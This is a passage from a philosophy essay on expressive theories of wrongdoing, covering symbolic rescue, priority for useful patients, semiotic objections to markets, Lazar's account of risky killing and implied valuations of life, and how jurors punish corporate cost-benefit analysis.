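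Now suppose that digging has only one chance in ten of reaching the miner alive. Its causal expected utility falls to 0.1, so the symbolism must outweigh 4.9 lives. If symbolic utility shrank in proportion, it would fall from 10 to 1, below the symbolic utility of the supports, and no weight on symbolism could favour digging. But if a desperate attempt expresses as much concern as a safe one, the symbolic utility stays at 10 and Ws need only exceed about 0.61. Keeping it at 10 fits people's admiration for rescuers who refuse to give up, but it also makes the formula easy to abuse. Even with one chance in a thousand, a weight of 0.63 would justify spending the whole budget on digging.

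Even if we agreed on the numbers, we couldn't use the formula to work out what the district ought to do, because Nozick offers a theory of rational choice and acknowledges that symbolic meanings, like desires, can be bad. The symbolic utility also belongs to the people making the decision, and the miners who will die under the old supports get nothing from the district's sense of having expressed its values. Nye's charge of narcissism seems to apply here too.

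### Adams on being for the good

Robert Adams, an American philosopher, gives symbolic action a moral basis that doesn't depend on what the agent finds meaningful. In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), he argues that we can be for something good even when we can't bring it about. In *A Theory of Virtue* (2006), he describes virtue as lasting excellence in being for the good, which includes loving, respecting, promoting and protecting good things, and standing up for them symbolically.

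Adams thinks symbolic action matters especially when we are helpless. Someone who can't cure a dying friend can still sit with her, and the visit isn't pointless just because it doesn't prolong her life. Nozick similarly suggests that treating people with respect puts us "on the side of" what is valuable. But Adams thinks that what an act stands for must really be good, so a duellist can't justify shooting someone merely by pointing out how much honour means to him.

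Adams's view makes good sense of a rescue team that keeps digging after hope has almost gone, when it can do nothing more useful. It gives less support to the district, which does have a more useful option. Buying the supports is also a way of being for human life, and it protects more people.

### Whether it is odd to honour life by saving fewer lives

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about cases like the miner's since the 1960s. Keating (2005), in *Pricelessness and Life*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with distinguishing actual lives from "statistical" ones in 1968. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi had already pointed out that societies accept deaths for convenience. For example, governments built the Mont Blanc tunnel to shorten the journey from Rome to Paris, knowing that about one worker would die for each kilometre. Calabresi later worried that it seemed irrational to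 spend millions rescuing identified people when the same money would save many more if spent on general safety.

The legal philosopher Charles Fried challenged the economists' approach in *The Value of Life* (1969) and *An Anatomy of Values* (1970). He didn't accept the symbolic defence of rescue either, because he found it odd to symbolise our concern for human life by doing less than we could to save it. If the rescue matters because it honours life, and the supports would save more lives, the district seems to have chosen the worse way to honour life.

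One answer is that the symbol itself may protect lives. Keating quotes Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt's remark that refusing to save lives is "horribly costly" to the extent that our institutions depend on the belief that life is beyond price. A district that leaves one man to die may find it easier to neglect the next, and miners who no longer expect rescue may refuse dangerous but necessary work. These effects may be real, but they are ordinary consequences and belong in the causal term of Nozick's formula. If they would cause more than four deaths, digging saves more lives overall and Fried has no reason to object.

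A better answer is that the man underground gives the district a reason to help him, and his rescuers can act on that reason without trying to symbolise anything or thinking about human life in general. Anderson and Pildes's principle E limits how we pursue our goals rather than setting one, so someone can also respect people without always saving the greatest number. Rescuing the man is like feeding the hungry person in front of you, which isn't odd in the way that building a monument with the famine fund would be.

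This makes digging reasonable, but it doesn't show that buying the supports would be disrespectful. The five people who would die without the supports also give the district a reason to act, even though nobody knows who they are and each of many miners now faces only a small risk. Keating argues in a different context that we respect the pricelessness of life by endangering people only for the sake of something comparably valuable, not by refusing all trade-offs. By this standard, leaving the miner to die so that the district can build a car park would be wrong, but leaving him so that five other people will live seems acceptable.

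### Whether people are only responding to a face

People who favour the rescue may think that abandoning the miner would express something terrible, or they may care more about someone with a name and a face. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) studied the second possibility in *Sympathy and Callousness*. They paid people $5 to fill in surveys, then gave them a chance to donate some of it to the charity Save the Children. Participants who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.83. Those who instead read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans gave an average of $1.17.

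When the experimenters told other participants beforehand that people tend to give more to identifiable victims, the average donations were $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the statistical victims. Learning about the bias almost closed the gap, but it did so by making people less generous to Rokia. In another experiment, people gave $2.38 when they read only about Rokia, $1.14 when they read only the statistics, and $1.43 when they read both.

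These results seem to count against a symbolic explanation. Nozick suggests we should distrust a symbolic meaning if we would no longer want to act on it once we knew what gave rise to it. Many participants seem to have had this reaction. If they had thought helping Rokia expressed something important, a short lesson in psychology should have made less difference.

However, the effect may be much smaller than the early experiments suggested. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, combined 41 experimental studies and found an average correlation of 0.05, so identifying the victim explained about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in people's responses. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed that literature and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They then repeated two of the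 2007 experiments with about a thousand people online and found no effect. Their participants made only hypothetical donations, though, so an effect on donations of real money remains possible.

Maier and colleagues suggest that people may be responding too little to the number of victims, rather than giving extra help to a single identified one. This would weaken the intuition about the miner in another way. Someone who feels much the same about one death as about five hasn't taken in the difference, so he hasn't judged that the symbolism of rescue outweighs four lives. But none of these studies asked people to choose between rescuing one person and preventing several deaths, or asked what they thought each choice expressed.

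### Treating the most useful patients first

Hospitals face a version of the same problem when treating one patient sooner would help others. A surgeon and a retired clerk may need the same operation equally badly. If the surgeon is treated first, she can go back to saving lives sooner. A semiotic objection to treating her first is an objection to what the practice would mean or convey about people.

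In *Meaning, medicine, and merit*, Mogensen (2019) argues that any principled objection to treating patients first because they are more useful to society rests on what the policy symbolises, at least in a public system like Britain's National Health Service. He cites surveys showing that many people dislike the idea. In one, 87 per cent of respondents strongly disagreed with giving priority to those who contribute more to society. The policy strikes many people as unequal, but Mogensen finds that most theories of equality don't explain why.

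He imagines two patients, Arkady and Baruq, who would benefit equally from treatment. Treating Arkady would also help Cathy and Desmond, who are worse off than either patient. The numbers represent each person's well-being at the start and under each choice.

| Person | At the start | If Arkady is treated | If Baruq is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkady | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Baruq | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cathy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
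| Desmond | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Treating Arkady widens the gap between the two patients, but it makes the whole group more equal. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is 0.4 if Arkady gets the treatment and 0.5 if Baruq does.

A coin toss leaves the choice of patient to luck, and few people find that unequal, so it isn't enough to object that people's talents are also largely a matter of luck. Doctors can't always decide by medical need alone, because they must use some other criterion when two patients' needs are the same. The health service could even give priority to surgeons purely for the sake of other patients' health.

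Mogensen then considers the view that equality means citizens relating to one another as equals. He objects that failing to treat someone as an equal usually consists in some more basic wrong, such as taking more than your share of the profits from a joint business. This resembles the circularity objection to expressive theories, but he notes an exception. If you tell me that I'm beneath you, representing me as inferior is itself the wrong. He thinks that treating useful patients first would convey a similar message, even if the officials responsible had no such thought.

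To explain how, he argues that a practice can take on the meaning of a better-known practice that it resembles. If a cartoonist draws a finance minister posed like Goya's *Saturn Devouring His Son*, the drawing depicts him as preying on people in his care, even if she didn't intend the resemblance. Likewise, giving useful patients priority resembles rewarding people for merit, so it suggests that some citizens deserve health care more than others. That suggestion is especially demeaning in Britain, where access to the NHS has become a sign of equal citizenship. Aneurin Bevan, the minister who founded the NHS, wouldn't let richer patients pay for its services because he feared creating one standard of care for them and another for everyone else.

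Only 39.2 per cent of the same respondents strongly disagreed with giving priority to parents of young children, which Mogensen takes as some support for his account. The account predicts less opposition in this case because society doesn't usually regard parenthood as a sign of unusual merit. But this evidence isn't very strong, since people may simply have been worried about the children.

### How much a semiotic objection can weigh

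Mogensen describes semiotic objections as both "powerful and flimsy". They are powerful because people care deeply about their status, which affects their self-respect, happiness and even health. He calls them flimsy because they don't identify anything wrong with a practice in itself and may not apply where the practice has a different meaning, not because they always have little weight. He leaves readers to judge whether the message sent by treating useful patients first outweighs the benefits.

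Suppose a private donor could pay to treat parasitic worms either in India or in a country with slower economic growth. The donor might choose India because healthier workers there would create more wealth for others. Mogensen thinks the semiotic objection, which concerns what such a choice symbolises, probably doesn't apply here, because the donor and the recipients don't share a public health system in which treatment is a sign of equal citizenship.

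Some people will feel uneasy about this choice too. Mogensen suggests that they are applying a meaning where it doesn't belong, like Western travellers who are disturbed by swastikas on Buddhist temples in Korea. He may be right, but the unease could also be evidence that the original objection wasn't entirely about meaning. He admits that some people's intuitions may fit better with the Kantian objection that the policy uses patients as mere means, which would apply equally to governments and donors. He rejects that objection because choosing among patients by their usefulness doesn't require treating anyone like an object.

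An expressive theorist who looks at the agent's reasons can agree with him about this. An official who treats the surgeon first because of the patients she will save is counting those patients' interests as well as the clerk's. If the policy is demeaning, that is because of its public meaning, which may change.

### Whether to revise a costly convention

Mogensen takes the idea of changing a practice's meaning from Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, who defended it in *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015). They were answering people who object to selling things such as kidneys because a market in them would express disrespect, even if it harmed and exploited nobody. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

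1. What it means to buy or sell something depends largely on social conventions, which differ from one society to another.
2. Conventions of meaning can have serious costs. If people won't allow a market because of what it would convey, they may lose benefits that include saved lives.
3. When a convention costs too much, we have good reason to revise it, or to ignore it if we can't.
4. So a semiotic objection can't show on its own that a market is wrong.

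One of their examples is the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who used to show respect for their dead by eating them. The practice spread kuru, a fatal brain disease. Even if the Fore had no other way to express respect, they could have adopted one, so it would have been absurd to say that they had to keep dying. Nozick similarly advises people whose symbolic acts have terrible consequences to look for an almost equally satisfying symbol that doesn't have them. However, he doesn't think symbolic meanings should always give way to consequences.

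Mogensen accepts much of this but thinks it goes slightly too far. Treating useful patients first could come to mean something different if the health service stopped regarding health care as something owed to every citizen, which he opposes, or if society became less preoccupied with merit, which he favours anyway. But having a good reason to change a convention doesn't mean we act wrongly if we keep it, because we may have more urgent things to do.

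David Dick, in *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* (2018), replies that Brennan and Jaworski overlook objections in which a message causes or forms part of another wrong. For instance, poor patients might stop seeking treatment if a hospital's policy convinced them that doctors cared less about them. James Stacey Taylor, in *Markets with Limits* (2022), denies that most critics of markets relied on meaning alone. Both replies limit how much Brennan and Jaworski's argument can achieve, but neither shows that an offensive meaning should outweigh lives when nothing else is wrong.

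Jacob Sparks raises a more fundamental challenge in *Can't Buy Me Love* (2017). He argues that part of what a market exchange expresses doesn't depend on convention, because exchanging one thing for another always expresses a preference. If a man sells his friend's secrets for $50, he shows that he prefers the money to staying loyal to her, and no new convention could change that.

Sparks's point also helps with the mine, although the district isn't buying or selling lives. Buying the supports shows that the district is willing to let one man die to save five, while keeping the $3 million to cut taxes shows that it is willing to let him die for money. A local tradition might make both choices look like abandonment, but only the tax cut shows contempt for his life. The miners could agree on a new tradition before the next accident, perhaps by deciding how many expected deaths would justify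 spending rescue money on prevention.

People can't reach such an agreement while a man is underground, and his family may take the decision as proof that nobody cared about him. Brennan and Jaworski would presumably tell the district to save the five anyway and explain why. That seems right when four extra lives are at stake, but it is less clear when a hospital would gain only a few hours of a surgeon's time by telling everyone else in the queue that they matter less.

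## Judging acts that put people at a small risk of death

The people in the mining district knew that a man would die if nobody dug him out. A driver who speeds through a village to save two minutes doesn't know that anyone will die, and very probably nobody will. But if he hits a child, it seems to matter whether he thought the chance of that was one in a million or one in ten. An expressive theorist needs a way to infer a person's regard for the people he endangers from the risk he accepts.

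### Three demolitions

In *Risky Killing*, Seth Lazar (2017) imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building for a minor commercial purpose and kills Bruce, who is inside through no fault of his own. Three versions of the case differ in how likely Allie thinks it is that someone is inside.

| Case | What Allie knows | Chance that someone is inside |
|---|---|---|
| Demolition 1 | A check found nobody, and the building is silent | 0.01 |
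| Demolition 2 | She hears a voice, which could be a television | 0.8 |
| Demolition 3 | She is certain that Bruce is inside | 1 |

Lazar thinks Allie's act is itself worse in the riskier versions. A natural alternative is that she does the same wrong each time, because Bruce dies each time, and that the riskier versions only make her more blameworthy. According to Lazar's principle, Risky Killing, when someone's act kills an innocent person, it is objectively worse, other things equal, the more likely it was, when she acted, to kill an innocent person. An innocent person is anyone who has done nothing to lose the protection of his right to life. "Worse" means more gravely pro tanto wrong, and "objectively" means in light of all the facts, including facts about what the agent believed.

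Lazar's first argument is about disrespect. In Demolition 3, Allie either doesn't care at all about Bruce's right to life or doesn't believe he has one, since his death bothers her no more than the deaths of the insects in the walls. She shows somewhat less disrespect in Demolition 2, and much less in Demolition 1. Lazar thinks disrespect rises roughly in proportion to the probability, and the more disrespectfully someone violates a right, the graver the wrong. This is the weak form of the expressive theory, because on his view violating Bruce's right is already wrong and the disrespect makes it worse.

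### What a risk implies about the value of a life

To explain how we can infer disrespect from the odds, Lazar asks what Allie must care about for her choice to make sense. Let B be the value to her of demolishing the building, V the value she puts on not killing an innocent person, and p the chance that she will kill one.

1. If she leaves the building standing, she is sure to kill nobody, which is worth V to her.
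2. If she demolishes it, she is sure to gain B and has a chance of 1 − p of killing nobody. Together these are worth B + (1 − p)V.
3. Demolishing it makes sense by her own standards only if B + (1 − p)V is at least V.
4. So B is at least pV, and V is at most B/p.

The implied valuation, B/p, is the highest value she can be placing on a life, relative to what she hopes to gain. The last column below shows the implied valuation if the demolition is worth $100,000.

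| Chance of killing someone | Most that she can value a life | If the gain is $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gain itself | $100,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 times the gain | $125,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 times the gain | $10 million |
| One in a million | 1 million times the gain | $100 billion |

Lazar says that valuing a life at only 1.25 times the profits of a demolition "egregiously underestimates" the victim's interests and standing. He suspects that even valuing it at 100 times the profits may be disrespectful.

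We can compare these with what economists call the value of a statistical life. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) puts it at $9.1 million for American transport policy. This means roughly that a million people would each pay $9.10 to get rid of a one-in-a-million risk of death, so together they would pay $9.1 million to prevent one expected death. It doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for that sum. By this standard, Allie may just about accept a chance of 0.01 for $100,000. She may not accept it for $50,000, because that would value a life at no more than $5 million.

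The implied valuation is only an upper limit on how much someone values other people's lives. Someone who takes a tiny risk may care a great deal about those lives, or may care nothing for them but never have had a reason to take a bigger risk. Lazar discusses a version of Demolition 1 in which Allie acts on a probability of 0.01 but would have gone ahead at 0.8. He thinks her act commits her only to accepting the smaller risk, and that her willingness to accept the larger one is a fault in her character. He compares her to a drunk who attacks a man because he wants a fight. If the attacker is also a racist, the victim may be dismayed to learn it, but it isn't part of the victim's complaint about this assault.

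The gain from taking a risk also depends on what else the person could have done. Suppose Allie could have searched the building once more for $50, and the search would certainly have found anyone inside. By not searching, she gains only $50 rather than the full value of the demolition. If the probability of killing someone is 0.01, she values a life at no more than $5,000. A person who accepts a small risk may therefore show great disregard for life if she could easily have removed it.

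### Whose estimate of the risk counts

Bruce knows he is inside the building, so in Demolition 1 and Demolition 2 he would have estimated a higher chance of his death than Allie did. Lazar uses Allie's own estimate when she acts, since we can't learn anything about her attitude from probabilities she doesn't know about.

Lazar requires Allie's estimate of the risk to be sincere and sane, but not reasonable. If she talks herself into believing that the chance is 0.01 while knowing that it is higher, the higher figure counts. If she believes that fire and falling masonry can't hurt people, different moral principles apply to her. To show that the estimate needn't be reasonable, Lazar imagines that Allie hears a scream and sincerely takes it for the call of a bushbaby, a small African primate whose scream sounds human. This is very unreasonable, because she is in central London and nowhere near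 the zoo. Still, he holds that she shows no more disrespect than if the building had been as safe as she thought.

Allie, like the nephew who cried at his aunt's funeral, may feel terrible about what she does to Bruce. Lazar replies that disrespect doesn't require ill will, and that going ahead despite her regret shows she is too indifferent to Bruce's standing. She might even think she is doing Bruce a favour by sending him to heaven, but Lazar thinks people can be wrong about their own attitudes.

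### The argument from security

Lazar's other argument starts from the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that some goods depend on what would happen if things were different. A friend who would drop you if you lost your money isn't a true friend, even if you stay rich and he stays loyal. Lazar thinks security is such a good. To be secure, you must avoid wrongful harm without depending on luck. He values security for its own sake because people who depend on luck have less control over their lives, and because security often consists in other people being reliably disposed not to hurt us.

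By going ahead in Demolition 2, Allie shows that she would go ahead whenever the chance of killing someone was 0.8 or less. In Demolition 1, she shows only that she would go ahead when it was 0.01 or less. She therefore makes Bruce's survival depend more on luck in Demolition 2.

Someone could object that Bruce has a more serious complaint than insecurity, since Allie killed him. Lazar answers by imagining that Charlie faces the same risk at the same time and miraculously survives. Charlie can complain that Allie made him insecure. Bruce would have had that complaint too if he had lived, and it would be strange if killing him removed it.

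This argument seems right, but it supports an expressive theory less than the argument from disrespect does. Someone could accept all of it and treat insecurity as one more kind of harm, without mentioning what the act expresses. The argument also makes it harder to set aside what Allie would have done in other circumstances. If she would have gone ahead at a chance of 0.8, Bruce was at her mercy to that extent, even if she only had to accept a chance of 0.01. Lazar admits that her real dispositions may matter more for security than her beliefs do.

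### Whether the extra risk makes the act worse or only the agent

Lazar answers the objection that attitudes concern only blame by describing cases in which blame and wrongdoing do not occur together. In one, Allie has been secretly drugged, which makes her reckless, and she demolishes the building despite a 0.8 probability that someone is inside. He thinks her act is as disrespectful and as wrong as in the original case, though she is probably blameless. In another, she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that someone is inside, but the building is empty and nobody had any prospect of being there. She is to blame for going ahead, even though she has wronged nobody.

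He adds that if Allie knows one option would disrespect Bruce more than another, she has a reason to choose the less disrespectful one. He thinks a critic who accepts this but prefers to speak of blameworthiness disagrees with him only about words.

The drug case is less decisive because we could say that the recklessness came from the drug and was never Allie's attitude. Thomson's objection also applies to the argument about what Allie has reason to do. Before the demolition, she has reason to prefer the safer option because it is less likely to kill someone, and she doesn't need to think about disrespect. The principle is more useful after a death, when we compare two killings to explain why one victim has the stronger complaint.

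The expressive theory can also affect what people may do when they aren't sure whether someone is innocent. In Demolition 4, Allie kills Bruce because she is 99 per cent sure that he is a sniper shooting into a crowd, but he is holding a camera. In Demolition 5, she sees him only dimly and kills him even though she thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that he is the sniper. Lazar thinks she wrongs him more seriously in Demolition 5.

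He illustrates the practical effect with invented numbers. Suppose that killing an innocent person counts as −100 if you are certain that he is innocent, and that the figure shrinks steadily toward −50 as you become more confident that he is an attacker. If there is an even chance that a man is an attacker, killing him has an expected value of 0.5 × −75, or −37.5. If every wrongful killing counted as −100, the expected value would be −50. So a goal worth 40 could justify killing him if the principle is true, but not if it is false.

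Lazar has used the same idea to explain why soldiers must spare civilians, who are more likely than combatants to be innocent in this sense. Benbaji (2017) argues in *The Lesser Evil Dilemma for Sparing Civilians* that this idea doesn't protect civilians as robustly as Lazar promises.

### Miscalculation, forgetfulness and very large gains

The implied valuation is most reliable when someone has estimated the risk correctly and decided to accept it for a modest gain. It becomes less reliable the more a case differs from this.

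Suppose an engineer misplaces a decimal point and approves a footbridge that is ten times as dangerous as she thinks. On Lazar's view, we should judge her approval by her mistaken estimate. That seems right, but it leaves out why she didn't check her arithmetic. If she skipped the check to get to lunch on time, knowing that errors of this kind sometimes kill people, we can apply the formula to that decision instead, counting lunch on time as the gain and the chance of a fatal mistake as the risk.

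She may also have estimated the probability correctly but not weighed it correctly. The derivation assumes that people weight each outcome by its probability, but many people treat a one-in-a-million chance as zero. A man who does this when he drives to buy milk hasn't decided that a million pints of milk are worth more than a stranger's life.

The formula doesn't work for people who never consider the risk. If the contractor had received no warning about the basement and never thought to check it, he would have no estimate of p. If we set p to zero, B/p has no upper limit, and the formula allows that he valued a human life infinitely. He would then look better than a contractor who thought about the danger and accepted a small risk, although he may have cared much less about human life.

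Anderson and Pildes can fault a person for failing to notice that an act is dangerous. Lazar mentions the possibility that an act may convey an attitude regardless of what the agent thinks, just as a swear word may be rude even when an infant says it. The probability of death supported by the evidence would then matter more than the agent's own estimate. Lazar doesn't develop the idea because it would need an account of how acts get their social meaning. Anderson and Pildes have such an account, but it would also condemn some people for an attitude they never had.

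The formula handles very large gains badly because it compares a life only with the gain. A developer who accepts a 0.8 chance of killing someone for $10 billion can be valuing a life at up to $12.5 billion. That doesn't make him more respectful than Allie, who did the same for $100,000. He may have regarded the victim as she did but had more money at stake. The formula can identify people who put a low price on a life, but someone who demands a high price may still be treating the life as something he is entitled to sell.

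When an act saves other lives, the formula can imply that the agent places a high value on the life she puts at risk. Lazar imagines that the building is about to collapse onto a school and kill scores of children unless Allie demolishes it at once. If she would save fifty children with a 0.8 probability of killing Bruce, her choice is consistent with valuing his life at up to 62.5 times that of a child. Lazar still thinks that she disrespects Bruce and makes him insecure, though she is justified overall. Even if saving so many children cancels the disrespect, he argues, disrespect helps explain why killing one person as a side effect is justified only by saving five people, and not just one or two.

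It is hard to see how Allie disrespects Bruce when she demolishes the building to save the school. She has weighed his life against fifty others and would not have demolished the building for anything much less important. She may owe his family an apology and compensation, but we can explain that by saying she infringed his right to life. Lazar's point about security is more plausible here, since Bruce was in just as much danger whatever her reasons were.

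The inference also fails when the agent wants the victim dead. Lazar imagines Allie playing Russian roulette with Bruce, using a revolver with 1,000 chambers. He thinks that if she kills Bruce, she wrongs him more with 999 bullets loaded than with one. Derek Parfit denies that the number matters in cases like this, and Lazar suggests that Allie's malice makes the difference hard for us to notice. But if she loaded one bullet because she had only one, it is hard to believe that she respected Bruce more. The number of bullets indicates her attitude only if she chose it or would rather Bruce lived.

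### One product and two million users

Suppose a firm sells a heater that carries a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of its two million users. Whether one user dies has no effect on the others' chances.

- The expected number of deaths is 2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2.
- The chance that nobody dies is (1 − 1/1,000,000) raised to the power of 2,000,000, which is about 0.135.
- The chance that at least one person dies is therefore about 0.865, or a little over 86 per cent.

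The firm could remove the danger by fitting a $1 valve but decides not to. We can look at this decision from the point of view of each user, who faced a tiny risk of death, or from the point of view of whoever dies, whose death was the sort the firm had every reason to expect.

The firm's decision implies the same value for a life whether we consider one user or all of them. The firm saves $1 by exposing one user to a one-in-a-million risk of death, so it values her life at no more than $1 million. It saves $2 million by accepting two expected deaths, which is also $1 million per life. This is about a ninth of the American transport figure, so the firm has shown too little regard for its users either way. If the valve cost $20, both figures would be $20 million, and the decision would look much more reasonable.

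Risky Killing gives a different result because it depends on the probability of killing someone, not on the ratio of that probability to the gain. If the act is selling one heater, the probability is one in a million. If the act is putting the heater on the market, it is over 0.86, higher than in Demolition 2.

Lazar leans toward the larger number, although he says he hasn't settled the question. Suppose Allie knows there is a 0.8 chance that one of ten people, each equally likely to be there, is in the building. The chance that she will kill Bruce is now only 0.08, but she seems to wrong him just as much as if he were the only person who might be inside. Lazar suggests this is because she disrespected someone whose moral standing was equal to everyone else's, and it makes little difference which of the ten he was. By the same reasoning, the dead user could complain that the firm went ahead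 when it was more likely than not to kill someone.

Whether we judge each sale separately or the product line as a whole can make a large difference. Suppose, using Lazar's invented weights, that a killing counts as about −50 when the chance of killing was tiny and −100 when it was certain. The two expected deaths then count as about −100 in total if we judge each sale separately, but about −186 (−93 each) if we judge the whole product line.

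However, each new user of the heater brings another benefit as well as another risk, whereas the value of demolishing the building is the same however many people might be inside. Suppose 200 small firms each sell the same heater to 10,000 people. Each firm has only about a 1 per cent chance of killing anyone, but together they can expect two deaths, as many as the large firm. It would be odd if the large firm showed its customers far more disrespect just because it had more of them. The ratio of the gain to the expected deaths avoids this problem and seems a better guide to a firm's regard for life.

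Expressive theorists can disagree about which point of view to take. Under Anderson and Pildes's rule R, the test is whether saving money on valves is a good enough reason to sell the heater as it is, given the unintended consequences. Someone who cared about the users would be concerned about two expected deaths, so applying R means considering the people who will die, even though nobody knows who they are. If public meaning decides the matter, it will probably favor the same point of view, because once people see a dead user's name and photograph, they will think the firm let her die to save a dollar.

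Hampton's theory fits better with each user's point of view, because it requires a particular victim whom the wrongdoer has diminished. The firm has ranked a one-in-a-million risk to a user's life below $1, not anyone's life itself, and she probably does the same when she crosses a road to buy a cheaper sandwich. Hampton could reply that the firm owes the user reasonable care, but she would then need to explain how much care is reasonable before she could say whether the firm had diminished anyone.

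### Whether it matters that nobody knows who will die

One argument for looking at expected deaths is that each user's complaint, taken alone, is easy to outweigh. Suppose the firm can afford either to fit the valves or to prevent one of its workers from losing a finger, which will otherwise certainly happen. If we discount each user's complaint by her one-in-a-million chance of dying, the worker's complaint seems stronger than any of theirs, so the firm would have to save his finger and let two users die.

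Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, avoids this conclusion by discounting complaints by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, rather than by each individual's chance of suffering it. On his view, there is an 86 per cent chance that somebody will have a complaint against death, which is far more serious than the loss of a finger. He argues that not knowing who the victim will be doesn't weaken the case for preventing the greater harm, even when the risk is a matter of genuine chance in nature, so that there is no fact about who would have died. When we also don't know how many people will die, he thinks we should still prevent the greatest expected harm rather than favour identifiable victims.

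Most people judge knowingly causing statistical deaths much less severely than knowingly killing one person. The owner of a large construction company may be sure that some of her workers will die over the next twenty years. Few people would judge her as harshly as a foreman who sends a man onto a scaffold he knows will collapse. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons defends this judgement in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He argues that knowingly concentrating a grave risk on one person is especially hard to justify, and that expanding an activity doesn't by itself make the person in charge more culpable, even though it makes her more certain that someone will die.

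Simons's first point shows something the implied valuation leaves out. Suppose a worker is caught in a machine and will die unless the firm shuts down the plant, which would cost $10 million. A firm that lets him die may still value his life at up to $10 million, which is more than the government's figure. Letting him die would be monstrous, while it may be reasonable to decline to spend $10 million on a guard that would remove a one-in-a-million risk from each of a million people, yet the formula gives the same answer in both cases.

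The difference seems to be what each person could accept. Each of a million people might sensibly prefer $10 to the removal of a one-in-a-million risk of death, but the man in the machine wouldn't agree to die for $10 million. A firm can therefore show proper regard for each of its users when it spreads a risk among them, but not if it concentrates that risk on one person.

This can excuse a firm only if the people who bear the risk also get something from it. Two million users may get cheaper heaters, while the same number of people living downwind of the factory may get nothing from its fumes. Lazar makes a similar point about driving. Everyone benefits from being able to put others at some small risk, so a driver who has a licence, is fit to drive and maintains his car doesn't show disrespect for the people he passes. He thinks this justifies only small risks that people impose on one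 another more or less equally. The driver who speeds through the village imposes more than his share of risk, so this doesn't justify his speeding.

Otsuka and Simons can both be right about the heater. When the firm decides where to spend its safety budget, it should give two expected deaths the same weight as the deaths of two identified people. But it doesn't show more contempt for its customers just by having more of them. The firm is at fault because the valve was cheap, and it would have been equally at fault with only ten customers.

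### How jurors react to firms that do the sums

Firms that calculate whether a safety improvement is worth its cost often get into more trouble than firms that don't. In 1999, a jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers were severely burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu (W. Kip Viscusi, *Corporate Risk Analysis*, 2000). Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victims, and the award was so large partly because the company had compared the risk of fires with the cost of changing the design.

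To test whether jurors punish this kind of analysis, Viscusi surveyed almost 500 jury-eligible American adults. Each read about a car accident and decided what the manufacturer should pay. The accident was the same in every version, but in some the company had analysed the risks and costs of a safety improvement and decided against it. The kind of analysis differed among these versions.

Doing an analysis made punitive damages more frequent, even when the company followed the methods government agencies use. A company that put a higher value on human life faced a larger penalty, apparently because jurors used that value as a starting point for setting the penalty.

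Viscusi thinks this is an error, because jurors compare the death in front of them with the small cost of preventing it and forget how unlikely the death was beforehand. In one example, a six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan came open in a crash. A better latch would have cost $0.50 a vehicle, plus $100,000 for new tools, and the jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. The value that refusing to spend the $0.50 places on a life depends on the probability of a death. If the old latch would kill someone in one van out of every million, that value is no more than $500,000. At one van in a hundred million, the limit is $50 million.

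But jurors who make this mistake may still reach the right verdict. If a life is valued at $9.1 million, the better latch was worth $0.50 per van if it would save at least one life for every 18 million vans. The new tools were worth their cost if they would prevent at least about 0.01 expected deaths. Chrysler maintained that the latch posed no significant risk.

Viscusi attributes the jurors' reaction to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was once we know it happened. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, doubts that the study shows this. All the participants knew about the accident, and Viscusi didn't show that those who read about a risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely. He varied the basis on which the company decided not to spend more on safety. MacCoun suggests that the jurors may have had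 different values from the economists, and may have been judging how blameworthy the company was. He recalls the outcry over the Ford Pinto, when people learned that Ford had decided against an $11 alteration that it expected to prevent almost 200 deaths from burns.

An expressive theory can explain part of the reaction. A company that has done an analysis knows it is putting people in danger, whereas one that hasn't may not have realised this. If jurors assumed so, they had a reason to think worse of the company that knew. What the company included in its calculation also matters. The boy's family accused Chrysler of having "coldbloodedly" worked out that admitting and fixing the defect would cost more, in bad publicity and lost sales, than fighting the resulting lawsuits. If that was true, Chrysler counted the deaths only as legal costs. A company that uses the government's figure treats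 a death as a loss to the person who dies, and is willing to spend its own money to prevent it.

Under the same theory, the effect of the higher valuation looks like a mistake. A company that values a life at $4 million in its calculations shows more regard for its customers than one that values it at $1 million, so jurors punishing disregard should have been more lenient toward it. They seem to have let the company's figure influence their own.

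Both explanations may be partly correct. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a book by Viscusi and four colleagues on about twenty experiments with mock jurors and juries. One of the book's main findings is that jurors share moral intuitions about how reprehensible a company's conduct was but choose erratic amounts of money to punish it. Their anger could therefore be a response to disregard even if the size of the award is not.

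But some of the jurors' beliefs about risk were wrong. Viscusi reports in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that their errors were especially large when the loss was great and its probability low. A sample of state judges had fewer mistaken beliefs about risk and were less inclined to think that companies should eliminate it altogether. Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* describes a later experiment in which mock jurors still punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards depended on how lawyers presented the analysis.

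The original study did not compare a company that weighed a known danger with one that knew about the danger but never weighed it. That comparison would give better evidence of whether jurors object to disregard for customers' lives or to the weighing itself. Under a theory that looks at the agent's reasons, the second company's conduct should be at least as wrong, because the company gave no thought to its customers' lives.

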